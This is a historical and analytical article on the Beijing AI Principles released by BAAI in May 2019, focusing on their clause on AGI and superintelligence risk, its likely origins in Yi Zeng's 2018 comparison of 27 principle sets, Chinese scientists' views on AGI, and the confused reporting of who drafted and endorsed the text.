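# The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 and Their Clause on General and Superintelligent AI

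## What the Beijing AI Principles are and the setting they came from

The Beijing AI Principles are fifteen short principles for the research, use and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute supported by China's science ministry and the city of Beijing, released them on 25 May 2019. Seven deal with research and development, three with use and five with governance. Most cover topics familiar from earlier lists, such as privacy, fairness and safety. The fifteenth drew notice because it encourages continuing research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can do, and of superintelligence, which is AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Few institutions that published AI principles at the time raised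 either subject. A commentary in TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, argued that the Beijing text had more substance than the principles published days earlier by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy economies, partly because it addressed these risks.

The principles have no legal force, and the central government did not issue them. According to TechNode, the State Council, China's cabinet, neither wrote nor endorsed the text, though the science ministry had "very likely" approved its publication. On 17 June 2019, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI. Arcesati (2021), in *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests*, a study for the German research institute MERICS, treats these eight as the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics and the fifteen Beijing principles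 as a key earlier document. TechNode dates the release of the Beijing text to 28 May, but the official English version, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, gives 25 May. *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), published by the state news agency Xinhua on 26 May, also says the principles were unveiled on 25 May.

### Why so many lists appeared between 2016 and 2019

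An AI principles document is a list of values or rules for AI that a company, state or institute publishes, normally without legal force. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) covers 88 such documents from 2016 to July 2019, ranging from one-page codes of ethics to policy strategies of more than a hundred pages. Governments and other public bodies wrote 50 of them, companies 20, and non-governmental organisations 18. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* counts 112 documents from 25 countries over much the same period, and a later review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), counts 200. None of these totals is definitive, because the line between a list of principles and a national strategy is a matter of judgement, but they all show that the genre grew very fast.

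The technology accounts for part of the growth. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, note that people had debated the ethics of AI since the 1960s, but the debate went mainstream only when machine learning greatly increased what the systems could do and how many people they affected. That explains why institutions were concerned, but not why they published lists. Schiff and colleagues suggest six motives for publishing: to do good, to gain an economic or political advantage, to plan the institution's own conduct, to change its surroundings (as when firms publish a voluntary code in the hope of heading off stricter law), to be seen as responsible, and to be seen as a leader. They quote India's national strategy, which lists the governments that had already published AI papers and concludes that India must "take the plunge". They also admit that they have no systematic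 way to infer motives, and that several can operate at once.

The wish for a place in the conversation probably mattered in Beijing. TechNode observed that Chinese researchers could read the English-language lists while few people outside China knew what Baidu or Tencent had said on the subject, since company representatives had mostly spoken in Chinese to a home audience. BAAI published in English. A short sequence, which draws on TechNode's timeline and on Morley and colleagues, gives an idea of the company that the Beijing text joined:

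- 3 October 2017: DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, releases its "Ethics & Society Principles".
- 9 April 2018: OpenAI, then a non-profit, publishes its Charter in English and Chinese.
- 16 April 2018: a committee of the British House of Lords publishes "AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?"
- 26 May 2018: Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, sets out its AI principles at a conference in Guizhou.
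- 7 June 2018: Google publishes its AI principles.
- September 2018: IBM releases "Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence".
- 3 December 2018: Jason Si of Tencent's research institute describes that company's approach in a speech.
- April 2019: the European Commission publishes the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of its expert group.
- 22 May 2019: the OECD announces its principles on AI.
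- 25 May 2019: BAAI releases the Beijing AI Principles.

More states backed the OECD text than had backed its predecessors. All thirty-six member countries adopted it, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD called it the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has five principles about values and five recommendations to policymakers. China, which is not an OECD member, did not adopt it.

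Morley and colleagues thought the Beijing text strikingly close to the Western ones. By 2019 reviewers had begun to see agreement on what AI ethics should cover. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents and, as Morley and colleagues report, found no principle common to all of them, though transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. Morley and colleagues used five headings (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice, and explainability with accountability) and found Beijing principles that fit each one. They were surprised that the agreement now reached beyond Europe and the Western world. They called it "fragile" because the lists use different words that may differ in meaning, and because no law stops a country or company from switching to another set when that suits it.

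The table in which Morley and colleagues compare the lists includes only the Beijing principles on research and development. It leaves out the clause on AGI and superintelligence, which is under governance. A reader who knew the Beijing text only from that table would see its resemblance to the other lists but miss the unusual part.

### What the national plan of 2017 asked for

China's own policy gave its institutions a further reason to write such a list. In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It is chiefly an industrial plan, which aims to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It also sets targets for ethics and law. China was to have initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in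 some areas by 2020. By 2025 it was to have the beginnings of a system of AI laws and ethical norms, along with the capacity to assess and control the security of AI, and by 2030 a more comprehensive system.

The State Council's plan also called for research into who bears civil and criminal responsibility when AI causes harm, and into how to protect privacy and property. Officials were to set up a system for tracing decisions and holding people accountable, and to speed up safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. The plan also called for an ethical code of conduct for people who design AI products, better assessment of AI's hazards and benefits, and preparation for emergencies. Supervision was to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, with the overall aim of keeping AI "secure and controllable". Abroad, China was to take part in the global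 governance of AI and study shared problems, including what the translators render as "robot alienation", which the passage does not define. The State Council set the task and the dates but left ministries, cities and institutes to write the ethical code.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

BAAI was one of the institutes that took up the task. It opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology convention in Beijing, with the science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor, Chen Jining, present (Deng, *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, Peking University, 2018). Huang, a computer scientist at Peking University, became its head. According to Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018), the city issued an AI action plan the same day, under the guidance of the ministry and the municipal government, and the new institute was part of it. Officials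 use the name Zhiyuan for both the plan and the institute. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) describes the arrangement as typical of Chinese administration, in which the central government sets a general direction and local bodies work out the concrete steps. It adds that the Zhiyuan plan had no major public document and no specific stated goals, which made its success hard to judge.

DigiChina lists the institute's academic backers as Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main scientific research body. Its corporate backers were Baidu, ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), Megvii (which makes facial recognition software), Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi. The city government and Haidian District, where many of Beijing's universities are located, directed and supported the institute. According to Deng, BAAI was the third in a series of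 new research institutes in the city, after one for brain science and one for quantum information.

BAAI describes itself as a non-profit institute for long-term research on the fundamentals of AI, where scientists can enter a "no man's land" that others have not explored. Early on it named four research areas: the mathematical foundations of AI, machine learning, the structure of intelligent systems and their chips, and information search and extraction. It put much of its effort into recruitment. Its scholars' programme aimed to recruit 300 leading Chinese AI experts in three years, offering generous stipends and a free choice of project, apart from subjects on an unpublished negative list. Although companies had helped found the institute, the 65 scholars DigiChina counted in January 2020 were nearly all academics, and only four worked in the private sector.

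BAAI also had a small ethics arm, the Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety, under Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles. The centre's job was to explore principles of ethics and safety and then put them into practice. At BAAI's October 2019 conference, covered in Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), Huang listed the principles among the institute's first-year achievements and presented them as a "Beijing plan" for guiding AI's healthy development. He used their Chinese title, which translates literally as the Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence.

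### AGI, superintelligence, strong AI and augmented intelligence

The Beijing text has no definitions, and its last clause contains three terms that a newcomer may not know. AI systems in 2019 did particular jobs, such as recognising faces, translating or playing the board game Go, and skill at one gave a system no skill at the others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a single system with something like the range of a human mind. A superintelligence, also written ASI, would far exceed the best people at nearly everything, including science, planning and persuasion. A program that beats every human player at Go is not a superintelligence, because it is superhuman only at Go.

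"Strong AI" is the term readers will meet most often in Chinese debate. It usually means AI with general, human-level ability, in contrast to weak AI, which handles specific tasks. Some speakers also use it to mean a machine with a mind or consciousness. A system might match people at every task without being conscious, so a writer who dismisses strong AI may be rejecting only one of these ideas.

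Augmented intelligence is different in kind because it combines human and machine abilities to help people think or work better. Examples range from a doctor who reads scans with software to a person with a computer link to the brain. China's 2017 plan included a similar research programme called "hybrid and enhanced intelligence", with work on systems that keep a human in the loop and on coordination between brains and machines. The State Council aimed for blended systems whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

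A later text on the website that carries the Beijing principles, *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), defines AGI as AI that reaches the human level in all aspects of cognitive ability, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses it in all aspects. It describes both as "having life", which present machine intelligence lacks. Most writers on AGI would not include life in the definition, and the 2023 wording does not show what the signatories of 2019 had in mind. The text does usefully separate people with augmented intelligence, whom it classes as human, from AGI and superintelligence, which it classes as AI inspired by human intelligence.

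In 2019, officials and research leaders in Beijing thought AGI and superintelligence were distant. At the October conference Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, said that strong AI was still rather remote and that mainstream applications used weak AI. He warned against underrating what AI would become by assuming it would stay as it was, and against being frightened by the belief that strong AI would arrive very soon. Huang, an institute director, told the same audience that AI was still at an early stage. Two speakers may not represent researchers in general, and Li had a policy to promote, but neither man seems to have expected the audience to disagree.

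The subject was not taboo, however. At the same opening session, Song-Chun Zhu of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a talk on the road to general AI. In describing the second mistake, Li was also warning against the fear that AGI would arrive soon, not against studying AGI that might arrive much later. The last clause of the Beijing AI Principles gives no date for AGI, so a researcher who thought it was fifty years away could sign without contradicting that view.

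## Chinese thinking on AGI risk before the principles, 2017–2018

Five months before BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles, their lead drafter, Yi Zeng, argued in print that such documents should plan for AGI. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles and found that most did not address AGI or superintelligence. All three worked at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A research centre of the science ministry supported the work under a project on the social ethics of AI, though nothing suggests that the ministry had asked for advice on AGI.

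The last clause of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* shares much of the paper's vocabulary. Zeng and colleagues recommended "long-term strategic design" for AGI and superintelligence, and wrote that long-term planning would make it possible to prepare for "potential risks" in advance. The clause, titled "Long-term Planning", encourages research on "potential risks" and asks for "strategic designs". Given this overlap and Zeng's part in both texts, the 2018 paper is the most likely direct source of the clause. The clause also covers augmented intelligence, which the recommendation did not mention.

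### How the study compared 27 documents

Thirteen of the documents came from academic bodies, non-profits and other non-governmental organisations, ten from companies, and four from governments and their advisory bodies. They included the OpenAI Charter and the Asilomar AI Principles, which a conference of AI researchers produced in 2017. Both discuss very advanced AI. Zeng and colleagues left out technical standards and older rules for robots. From each document they took the text stating the principles, usually the titles, plus any comments needed to understand them.

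They then sorted the contents into ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI together with superintelligence.

1. They chose keywords for each topic by hand. Humanity had eleven, among them "dignity", "well-being" and "common good". The AGI topic had three: "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence".
2. They widened the lists with word2vec, a method that represents each word as a long list of numbers (a vector) learned from the words that tend to appear near it, in this case in news stories. Words with related meanings end up with vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each keyword they ranked other words by this score, read down the ranking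 until they met one whose meaning had clearly drifted, and dropped everything below it. "Fairness" brought in "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". They also added some phrases with similar meanings.
3. They searched every document for the widened lists. A single appearance of any term was enough to count the topic as covered.
4. They gave each document a coverage score, the share of the ten topics that it mentioned.

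Searching with wider keyword lists found considerably more topics than searching with the original keywords alone. One document covered all ten topics. The German software company SAP's principles ranked tenth by keywords but only joint fourteenth by topics, because they discussed collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety at length but apparently left out sharing, accountability and AGI.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the three groups of publishers. Companies wrote more about collaboration than the others and less about security and privacy. Governments wrote more about security, and significantly less about accountability than academic bodies. The paper's explanations are guesses, for example that privacy and security are sensitive subjects for companies. These comparisons are weak because the sample includes only four government documents.

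The paper ends with three recommendations for people who write AI principles. First, academia and industry should give more weight to safety, which Zeng and colleagues thought many AI companies had not taken seriously. Second, institutions should make long-term strategic designs for AGI and superintelligence. Third, drafters should move from "human-centered" principles to "harmonious" ones, which would consider both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". Zeng and colleagues argued for linking the existing documents in a common framework rather than choosing one, because each covered something that others left out.

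The comparison tool went online as a public platform. By April 2019, a month before the Beijing release, users could compare principles by keyword, topic and paragraph, according to the platform's own description, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). Zeng therefore came to the drafting with a searchable collection of other institutions' principles and a view of what they lacked.

### What a keyword count can and cannot show

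The count is most reliable for the claim that mattered most to the Beijing text, that a majority of the 27 documents did not address AGI or superintelligence. A document that never uses those words or anything close to them almost certainly has no developed position on the subject. A majority of 27 is at least fourteen documents, and an error over one or two would make little difference.

A positive result means less, because a document that mentioned superintelligence once to dismiss it would score the same on this topic as one mainly about AGI. The method also depends on vocabulary. "Strong AI", the more common phrase in Chinese debate, was not among the three starting terms, and "human control" and "controllability" were keywords for safety. An author who worried about losing control of a very capable machine but did not call it AGI could therefore be counted under safety and not under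 AGI.

Zeng and colleagues noted that the same word can mean different things in different sets of principles. "Race" means competition between countries in the Asilomar principles but ethnicity in a trade union's list. "Self-improvement" is a dangerous property of an advanced AI system in the Asilomar principles, but the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence used the word for something it asked of its own members. Zeng and colleagues also cautioned that an institution that omitted a topic may have considered it and chosen to emphasize others.

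The sample also includes only one Chinese document among its 27, the Harmonious AI Principles, which Zeng himself had led. It omits Tencent's principles, which mentioned AGI, and Baidu's, from May 2018. The finding that most institutions ignored AGI therefore applies to American, European, Japanese and international bodies, and cannot show how common the concern was in China.

### The Harmonious AI Principles

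Zeng's Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018 ranked joint seventh by topics covered, with eight of the ten, but sixteenth by keywords because they went into little detail. Their main idea is that people and AI should live together as partners. *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (Gal, 2019) places Chinese, Japanese and South Korean attitudes on a scale from AI as a tool to AI as a partner. Heath's 2020 summary, which has the same title, describes Zeng's principles as seeking harmony through mutual respect, empathy and altruism. Under the principles, for instance, AI should have privacy and people should not be biased against machines.

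The safety principle follows the same pattern. *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019) gives an English wording in which designers should make AI avoid known and potential safety problems "for themselves, other AI, and human". Unlike most safety principles, this one protects AI as well as people.

Other documents in Zeng's collection took the opposite view. The engineering association IEEE wanted AI to remain subordinate to human judgement for the foreseeable future, without rights equal to human rights, and IBM thought it unrealistic that its systems would become conscious. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence was closer to Zeng. It had written that an AI must follow the society's guidelines as its members do to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

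*Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), a paper on AI engineering in China, also expressed the hope that human and machine intelligence could coexist there, with neither replacing the other, and credited the influence of Confucian ideas of harmony. Gal found, however, that official Chinese ethics work treated AI as a tool, while people experimented with partnership in local practice and popular culture. Zeng's principles were an academic proposal that went further than government policy.

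The harmonious principles make more sense as a proposal about future systems, because mutual respect needs two parties capable of it and the machines of 2018 were not. Zeng seems to have agreed about the machines. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides from November 2020, he wrote that existing machines process information but do not understand. The principles connect with AGI risk through their bearing on future systems. The slides list AI as tools, as partners and, in brackets, as competitors or enemies. If a future AI could be any of these, which one it becomes may depend on choices that people make much earlier, so there is reason to plan for AGI long before anyone can build it.

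The 2020 slides also help explain why the Beijing clause puts augmented intelligence next to AGI and superintelligence. Zeng drew a process in which machines become more like people and people more like machines, until both are what he called super-intelligent conscious living "becomings". Under that heading he listed all three terms. The diagram dates from eighteen months after the clause, so it can only suggest what he had in mind in 2019. The *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* later went further, predicting that traditional human beings would probably lose their place at the top of the "intelligence pyramid".

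### Warnings from a computer scientist and a philosopher

Other Chinese scholars besides Zeng raised the subject. Brian Tse's slides for a conference on beneficial AGI on 5 January 2019 collect, in English, statements by Chinese scientists, executives and political leaders. Tse wanted to persuade an international audience that China could be a partner in making AGI safe, so he had a reason to choose remarks that suited his case. The slides do not show how many Chinese researchers agreed with the people he quoted.

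The strongest warning came from Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, whom Tse introduced as one of China's foremost experts on machine learning. Zhou said that humanity would probably face its greatest crisis of survival the day strong AI emerged. He concluded that serious researchers who really believe their efforts will succeed "should not touch strong AI".

Zhou was not calling for a halt to all AI research. *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that he divided the field into strong and weak AI and held that current research was mainly on weak AI. On that view, his colleagues could follow his advice and continue nearly all their work. His quoted words do not make clear whether by strong AI he meant general ability or a machine with a mind of its own.

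The philosopher Zhao Tingyang accepted that superintelligence might still be some time away, but thought people had reason to prepare early because AI might bring about the irreversible end of humanity, or "at least the end of human history". His reasoning, that people should think about the event even if it is distant, is close to that of the later Beijing clause. Tse joined the two halves of the quotation with an ellipsis, so Zhao may have said more in between about how likely he thought the danger was.

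Tse also quoted Zeng as saying, apparently about a course, that it was meant to help students think about the effects of AI on a future society of people and machines and to "prevent existential and potential risks". An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The Beijing clause kept only the milder word "potential".

Such public remarks may not fully reflect private belief. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading researchers, points out that prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting the Party's guidelines and sometimes repeat a message they have received. Scholars have considerable freedom, however, where the leadership has not settled its view. The essay also notes that the scientists made most of their remarks in Chinese to home audiences, so they were unlikely to be trying to impress foreigners.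 It acknowledges that some speak about AI safety mainly to look far-sighted, and says this is more likely the more recent their interest is. This motive is less likely for people who spoke before 2019, when the subject brought less prestige.

Other researchers dismissed the subject. In February 2015, four years before the Beijing principles, a Chinese translation of a long American blog post on superintelligence spread widely on the messaging service WeChat. Wang (2015), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in *奇点理论*, a column on the theory of a technological "singularity", that the post mixed scientific fantasy with hand-drawn charts not based on real data. In the column's full title, Wang asks whether the theory is science or junk science.

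### Huang, Tan and the wish to build AGI

Huang Tiejun, who became head of BAAI in November 2018, expected AGI fairly soon and mostly looked forward to it. Tse quoted his reaction to a 2015 open letter on AI signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk: "optimistically speaking, it is almost within 15-30 years." If he said this soon afterwards, he meant between 2030 and 2045. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that his forecasts for AGI have stayed near 2045, the later end of that range.

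The same essay describes an article that Huang published in 2015 about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to one, and wrote that machines could copy the brain's functions, learn from accumulating data, run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves repeatedly. He hoped that such a mind would be less narrow than ours and that people might merge into its development. But he admitted that he might be too optimistic, and that it remained to be seen "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". Huang headed the institute that released the Beijing principles, and by then he had taken superintelligence seriously for at least four years, both as a hope and as a possible danger.

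Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke to a more powerful audience, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is a translation of his lecture. Tse quoted its statement that the leap from narrow to general AI was the "inevitable trend" of the next generation of AI development. The full lecture bears out the quotation. In it, Tan called human-level intelligence in machines the "grand ultimate goal" of the field, and cited an American government research plan, DeepMind's ambitions and Microsoft's laboratory for general AI in support.

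The full lecture, though, is more cautious than the excerpt. Tan told the legislators that general AI was still in its starting phase and would need medium- and long-term work on theory and technology. He attributed earlier slumps in AI research to unrealistic goals. He listed the belief that robots would rule the world within thirty years and enslave people as a public misconception, and he also criticised those who expected general intelligence very quickly. His "inevitable trend" is best read as a description of where research was going, not a prediction of when it would get there. He did warn of "loss of control over security", but he listed it among social problems such as loss of privacy and did not tie it to AGI.

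Companies and conferences openly discussed how to build AGI. At a large AI conference in Beijing in May 2017, a panel that included Huang debated whether deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, was the final answer to general AI or whether researchers needed another route (活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017) has the transcript). Tse's slides add examples from industry. Xu Wei, chief scientist for general AI at the chip company Horizon Robotics, described a long-term goal of machines that learn diverse tasks as efficiently as people do. Zhou Bowen, head of AI research at the online retailer JD.com, said that AGI had no timetable and faced seven major technical challenges. A Chinese white paper on AI security, also from 2018, recommended fixing hidden safety risks and promoting the move from narrow to general intelligence in the same sentence. In a later survey, *Whether We Can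 and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), most participants still thought that people should develop strong AI.

### Tencent's principle on future AGI

Tencent, the company behind WeChat, was both ambitious and cautious about AGI. Building AGI was one of the three strategic directions of its AI laboratory, founded in April 2016. Yao Xing, a vice president, called games the most important path to AGI. The laboratory produced a program for the board game Go, bots that beat the built-in opponent in the strategy game StarCraft II and, in December 2018, a system for multiplayer battle games that could compete with the top one per cent of human players.

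Tencent also had a set of AI principles, which Tse credited to its chief executive, Ma Huateng. Their English initials, ARCC, stand for available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. In Tse's account, they included a "precautionary principle" to ensure that any AGI or superintelligence "that may appear in the future serves the interests of humanity". This resembles the mission in the OpenAI Charter, and few other companies anywhere had mentioned AGI or superintelligence in their principles. As Tse quoted it, the principle does not specify who would judge whether a system served humanity, or what Tencent would do if one did not. It also does not commit Tencent to slowing its own work, which Zhou's advice would have required.

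Tencent later pressed for rules on AI, though on nearer-term issues. At the annual meetings of China's legislature and its advisory body in March 2019, the heads of Baidu and Tencent both submitted proposals for AI ethics principles. Tencent's proposal dealt with the social uses and effects of AI, according to Gal's essay for the British foundation Nesta.

By early 2019, a few prominent Chinese scientists, a well-known philosopher and one very large company had expressed concern about AGI or superintelligence, so BAAI's drafters did not need to take the idea from abroad. Only Zhou concluded that researchers should not pursue strong AI. Huang, Tan and Tencent wanted it, and they could all accept the Beijing clause, which encourages research on the risks without discouraging work on the systems themselves.

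Tse ended his slides by urging his listeners to support an emerging "Beijing Consensus in AI safety" through local partnerships, contact with researchers and technical workshops. Less than five months later, BAAI released its principles under a Chinese title that also means "Beijing Consensus". The text of the slides does not connect the phrase with BAAI, and the match may be a coincidence.

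## Who drafted, released and endorsed the principles

According to a note under the official English text of *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, BAAI led the release, and a group of institutions endorsed the text the same day. The group included Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (the Institute of Automation and the Institute of Computing Technology) and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA). News reports soon confused these roles. One called Zeng the head of BAAI, and others listed Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as signatories or co-authors.

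### Yi Zeng, the lead drafter

Zeng was 36 when BAAI released the principles. (Zeng is his family name, so Chinese reports often call him Zeng Yi.) According to Baidu's online encyclopedia, he joined the Institute of Automation in 2012 and rose from assistant researcher to full researcher. He also became deputy director of its centre for brain-inspired intelligence, a branch of AI that models machines on how the brain works. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*, he was a fellow at the think tank's China centre from 2018 to 2020. Some profiles have his education wrong. TIME (2023), for example, withdrew a statement that he was an undergraduate at the Academy.

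His early papers were about organising knowledge, including work published in 2013 on a Chinese knowledge base built from web data and in 2014 on linking data about neurons. His 2018 computer comparison of 27 sets of AI principles was not far removed from this, though by then he worked mostly on models of the brain. He and his colleagues wrote about spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do, and about drones that used brain-like models to make decisions.

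Two of the papers, from 2016 and 2018, share the title "Towards Robot Self-Consciousness". The earlier one describes a robot model of mirror neurons, nerve cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same, and applies it to recognising oneself in a mirror. The later one is about a robot's model of its own body. Few people who wrote AI principles had tried to give a machine a sense of self, and Zeng's attempt helps explain why he wrote about future AI as a partner with interests of its own.

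The encyclopedia's statement of Zeng's research aims describes reaching and then surpassing human-level intelligence as the ultimate goal of AI research, and copying the brain's methods as an important way to get there. Zeng also writes that researchers must pay full attention to risk, safety and ethics. The statement is undated, and the entry cites sources from as late as 2023, so he may have written it after the principles. But the papers on robot self-consciousness predate the principles, so Zeng, the lead drafter of a clause on the risks of AGI, was already doing research that he hoped would lead towards human-level AI.

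In February 2019 Zeng also joined the science ministry's new expert committee on AI governance, which issued the eight national Governance Principles in June. According to the committee's announcement, drafting them was its main task for the year. Zeng was therefore leading work on the Beijing principles that spring while serving on the committee that was preparing the national ones.

Zeng ran BAAI's ethics centre, not the whole institute. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) calls him "BAAI director", which an English reader would take to mean the head of the institute. Xinhua most likely shortened "director of a centre at BAAI". Huanqiu's report on BAAI's conference that October names Zhang Hongjiang as chairman of the board and Huang Tiejun as dean. GESDA, a science and diplomacy foundation in Geneva, calls Zeng's centre the Research Center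 on AI Ethics and Safety, as Huanqiu does in Chinese. The Berggruen Institute has "Governance" in place of "Safety", and BrainCog's *Yi Zeng*, a page on the site of his brain-modelling project, has "Sustainable Development". The centre may have changed its name over the years.

### The endorsers and the industry alliance

Most of the endorsers already had close ties to BAAI. Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Academy were its academic backers, and the Institute of Automation employed Zeng. Their support is good evidence that institutions close to BAAI agreed on the text, but it is not an independent judgement. Two of the Academy's institutes endorsed the principles, but the Academy as a whole did not.

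The official list is incomplete, since the note introduces the universities and institutes with "e.g." and ends with "etc." Photograph captions beneath it mention the release, a signing of the endorsement and a talk by Zeng on the design of the principles. The captions do not name the signatories, and the note does not explain what an endorser promised to do.

The note names no companies. Xinhua reported that those who unveiled the text included "an AI industrial league involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent", which describes the firms as members of the league rather than as participants in their own right. Other outlets left out the league. TechNode listed the three companies themselves as endorsers, as did Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*, which also listed BAAI as an endorser of its own document. Packt Hub's *Following EU, China releases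 AI Principles* reported that BAAI had developed the principles "in collaboration with" the three firms.

These reports list the universities and institutes in the same order as Xinhua, and Digital Watch repeats some of Xinhua's wording, so they probably derive from one announcement and are not independent evidence. None of them describes a company signing or quotes a company's representative. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent belonged to an alliance that endorsed the principles, but there is no good evidence that any of them signed separately. The "etc." in the official note could still cover endorsers it does not name.

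The difference matters to anyone who wants to hold the firms to the text, because a company that signs in its own name makes a public commitment, whereas an alliance may endorse a document without asking each member to adopt it. It is unclear how AITISA reached its decision. Of the three firms, only Baidu was among BAAI's founding corporate backers. Tencent already had its own principle on AGI and so had no obvious reason to object to the last clause, but that does not mean it signed.

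AITISA is also easy to confuse with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which also has many leading Chinese technology firms and universities as members. AIIA was founded in 2017 and released its own draft "joint pledge" on industry self-discipline on 31 May 2019, six days after the Beijing principles. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives the draft in English.

### The drafting and the release

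Very little information is available about how Zeng and his colleagues wrote the text. TechNode credited a "team with a good track record" and called Zeng one of the key authors, but did not name the others. BAAI does not seem to have published a draft for comment. At about the same time, though, AIIA gave its members and the public until 30 June to comment on its pledge, and the ministry's committee collected suggestions online, held repeated discussions among experts and sought opinions from various parties before it issued the national principles.

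The endorsers must have seen the Beijing text before the day of the ceremony, since they were ready to sign it. It is unknown whether any of them asked for changes, whether anyone objected to the clause on AGI and superintelligence, or whether that clause was in the first draft. Zeng is the clause's most likely author, given his 2018 paper, but no participant seems to have described the drafting in public.

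The blogger greentfrapp, an early reader of the Chinese text, suspected in *Beijing's AI Principles* that its brief, informal presentation and general language reflected a lack of extensive effort. This is a weak inference, because general language was normal in AI principles and Zeng had spent part of the previous year comparing other institutions' documents. The drafters may also have wanted a short text.

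The official note and the slides that Zeng used in November 2020 date the release to 25 May 2019. TechNode gives 28 May, but the text was public before then, since Xinhua's story of 26 May paraphrased several of the principles.

The correct release date is 25 May, and 28 May is probably when BAAI posted the principles online. The later date spread partly by copying. In October 2019 a German journal on data protection reprinted the text as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019). The reprint's opening sentence gives 28 May, but it is almost word for word the opening of TechNode's article, so it is not independent evidence for that date. China Daily's website also carried Xinhua's story with an update date of 28 May at the top of the page, which readers could mistake for the day of the event.

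### Official standing

The Beijing AI Principles call themselves "an initiative" in their opening paragraph, and neither the State Council nor the science ministry issued them. They create no authority to check compliance and no penalty for ignoring them, even for endorsers.

It is unclear how far the state supported the principles. TechNode described the text as China's first public-sector declaration of AI principles and a step towards an official position. It inferred that the ministry probably approved publication, but the only reason it gave was that the ministry backs BAAI, and it cited no official or document.

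Some circumstances make the inference more plausible. Zeng sat on the ministry's governance committee, so its officials could easily have known of his draft. The state news agency reported the release in English within about a day. Yin Yong, a vice mayor of Beijing, told BAAI's October conference that the institute was one of the "new-type" research bodies that the city strongly supported. A publicly funded institute would have been unlikely to announce a "Beijing" position on AI against the wishes of the ministry or the city. But officials may have raised no objection without approving the text, and nothing suggests that they reviewed it clause by clause.

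Later events suggest that the two sets of principles were distinct. When Li Meng, the vice minister of science and technology, opened the same conference, he cited the national principles of June as expressing China's basic attitude to responsible AI. In Huanqiu's account of his speech, he does not mention the Beijing principles, although BAAI was his host. Huang, BAAI's dean, brought them up. Zeng's 2020 slides also list the national principles, the Beijing principles and those of other organisations as separate items. The Beijing text is therefore evidence of what a well-connected group of Chinese researchers was willing to put its name to, but not that the central government had adopted a policy on AGI.

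### The Chinese and English texts

The word "Principles" in the English title groups the text with those of Google and the OECD, while "Consensus" in the Chinese title, 人工智能北京共识, puts more emphasis on the agreement between the institutions that signed. The Chinese title can also be confused with UNESCO's *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019), which covers schools and education planning and came out of a conference held in Beijing on 16–18 May, a week before BAAI's release. A reference to a "Beijing Consensus" on AI from May 2019 may mean either document.

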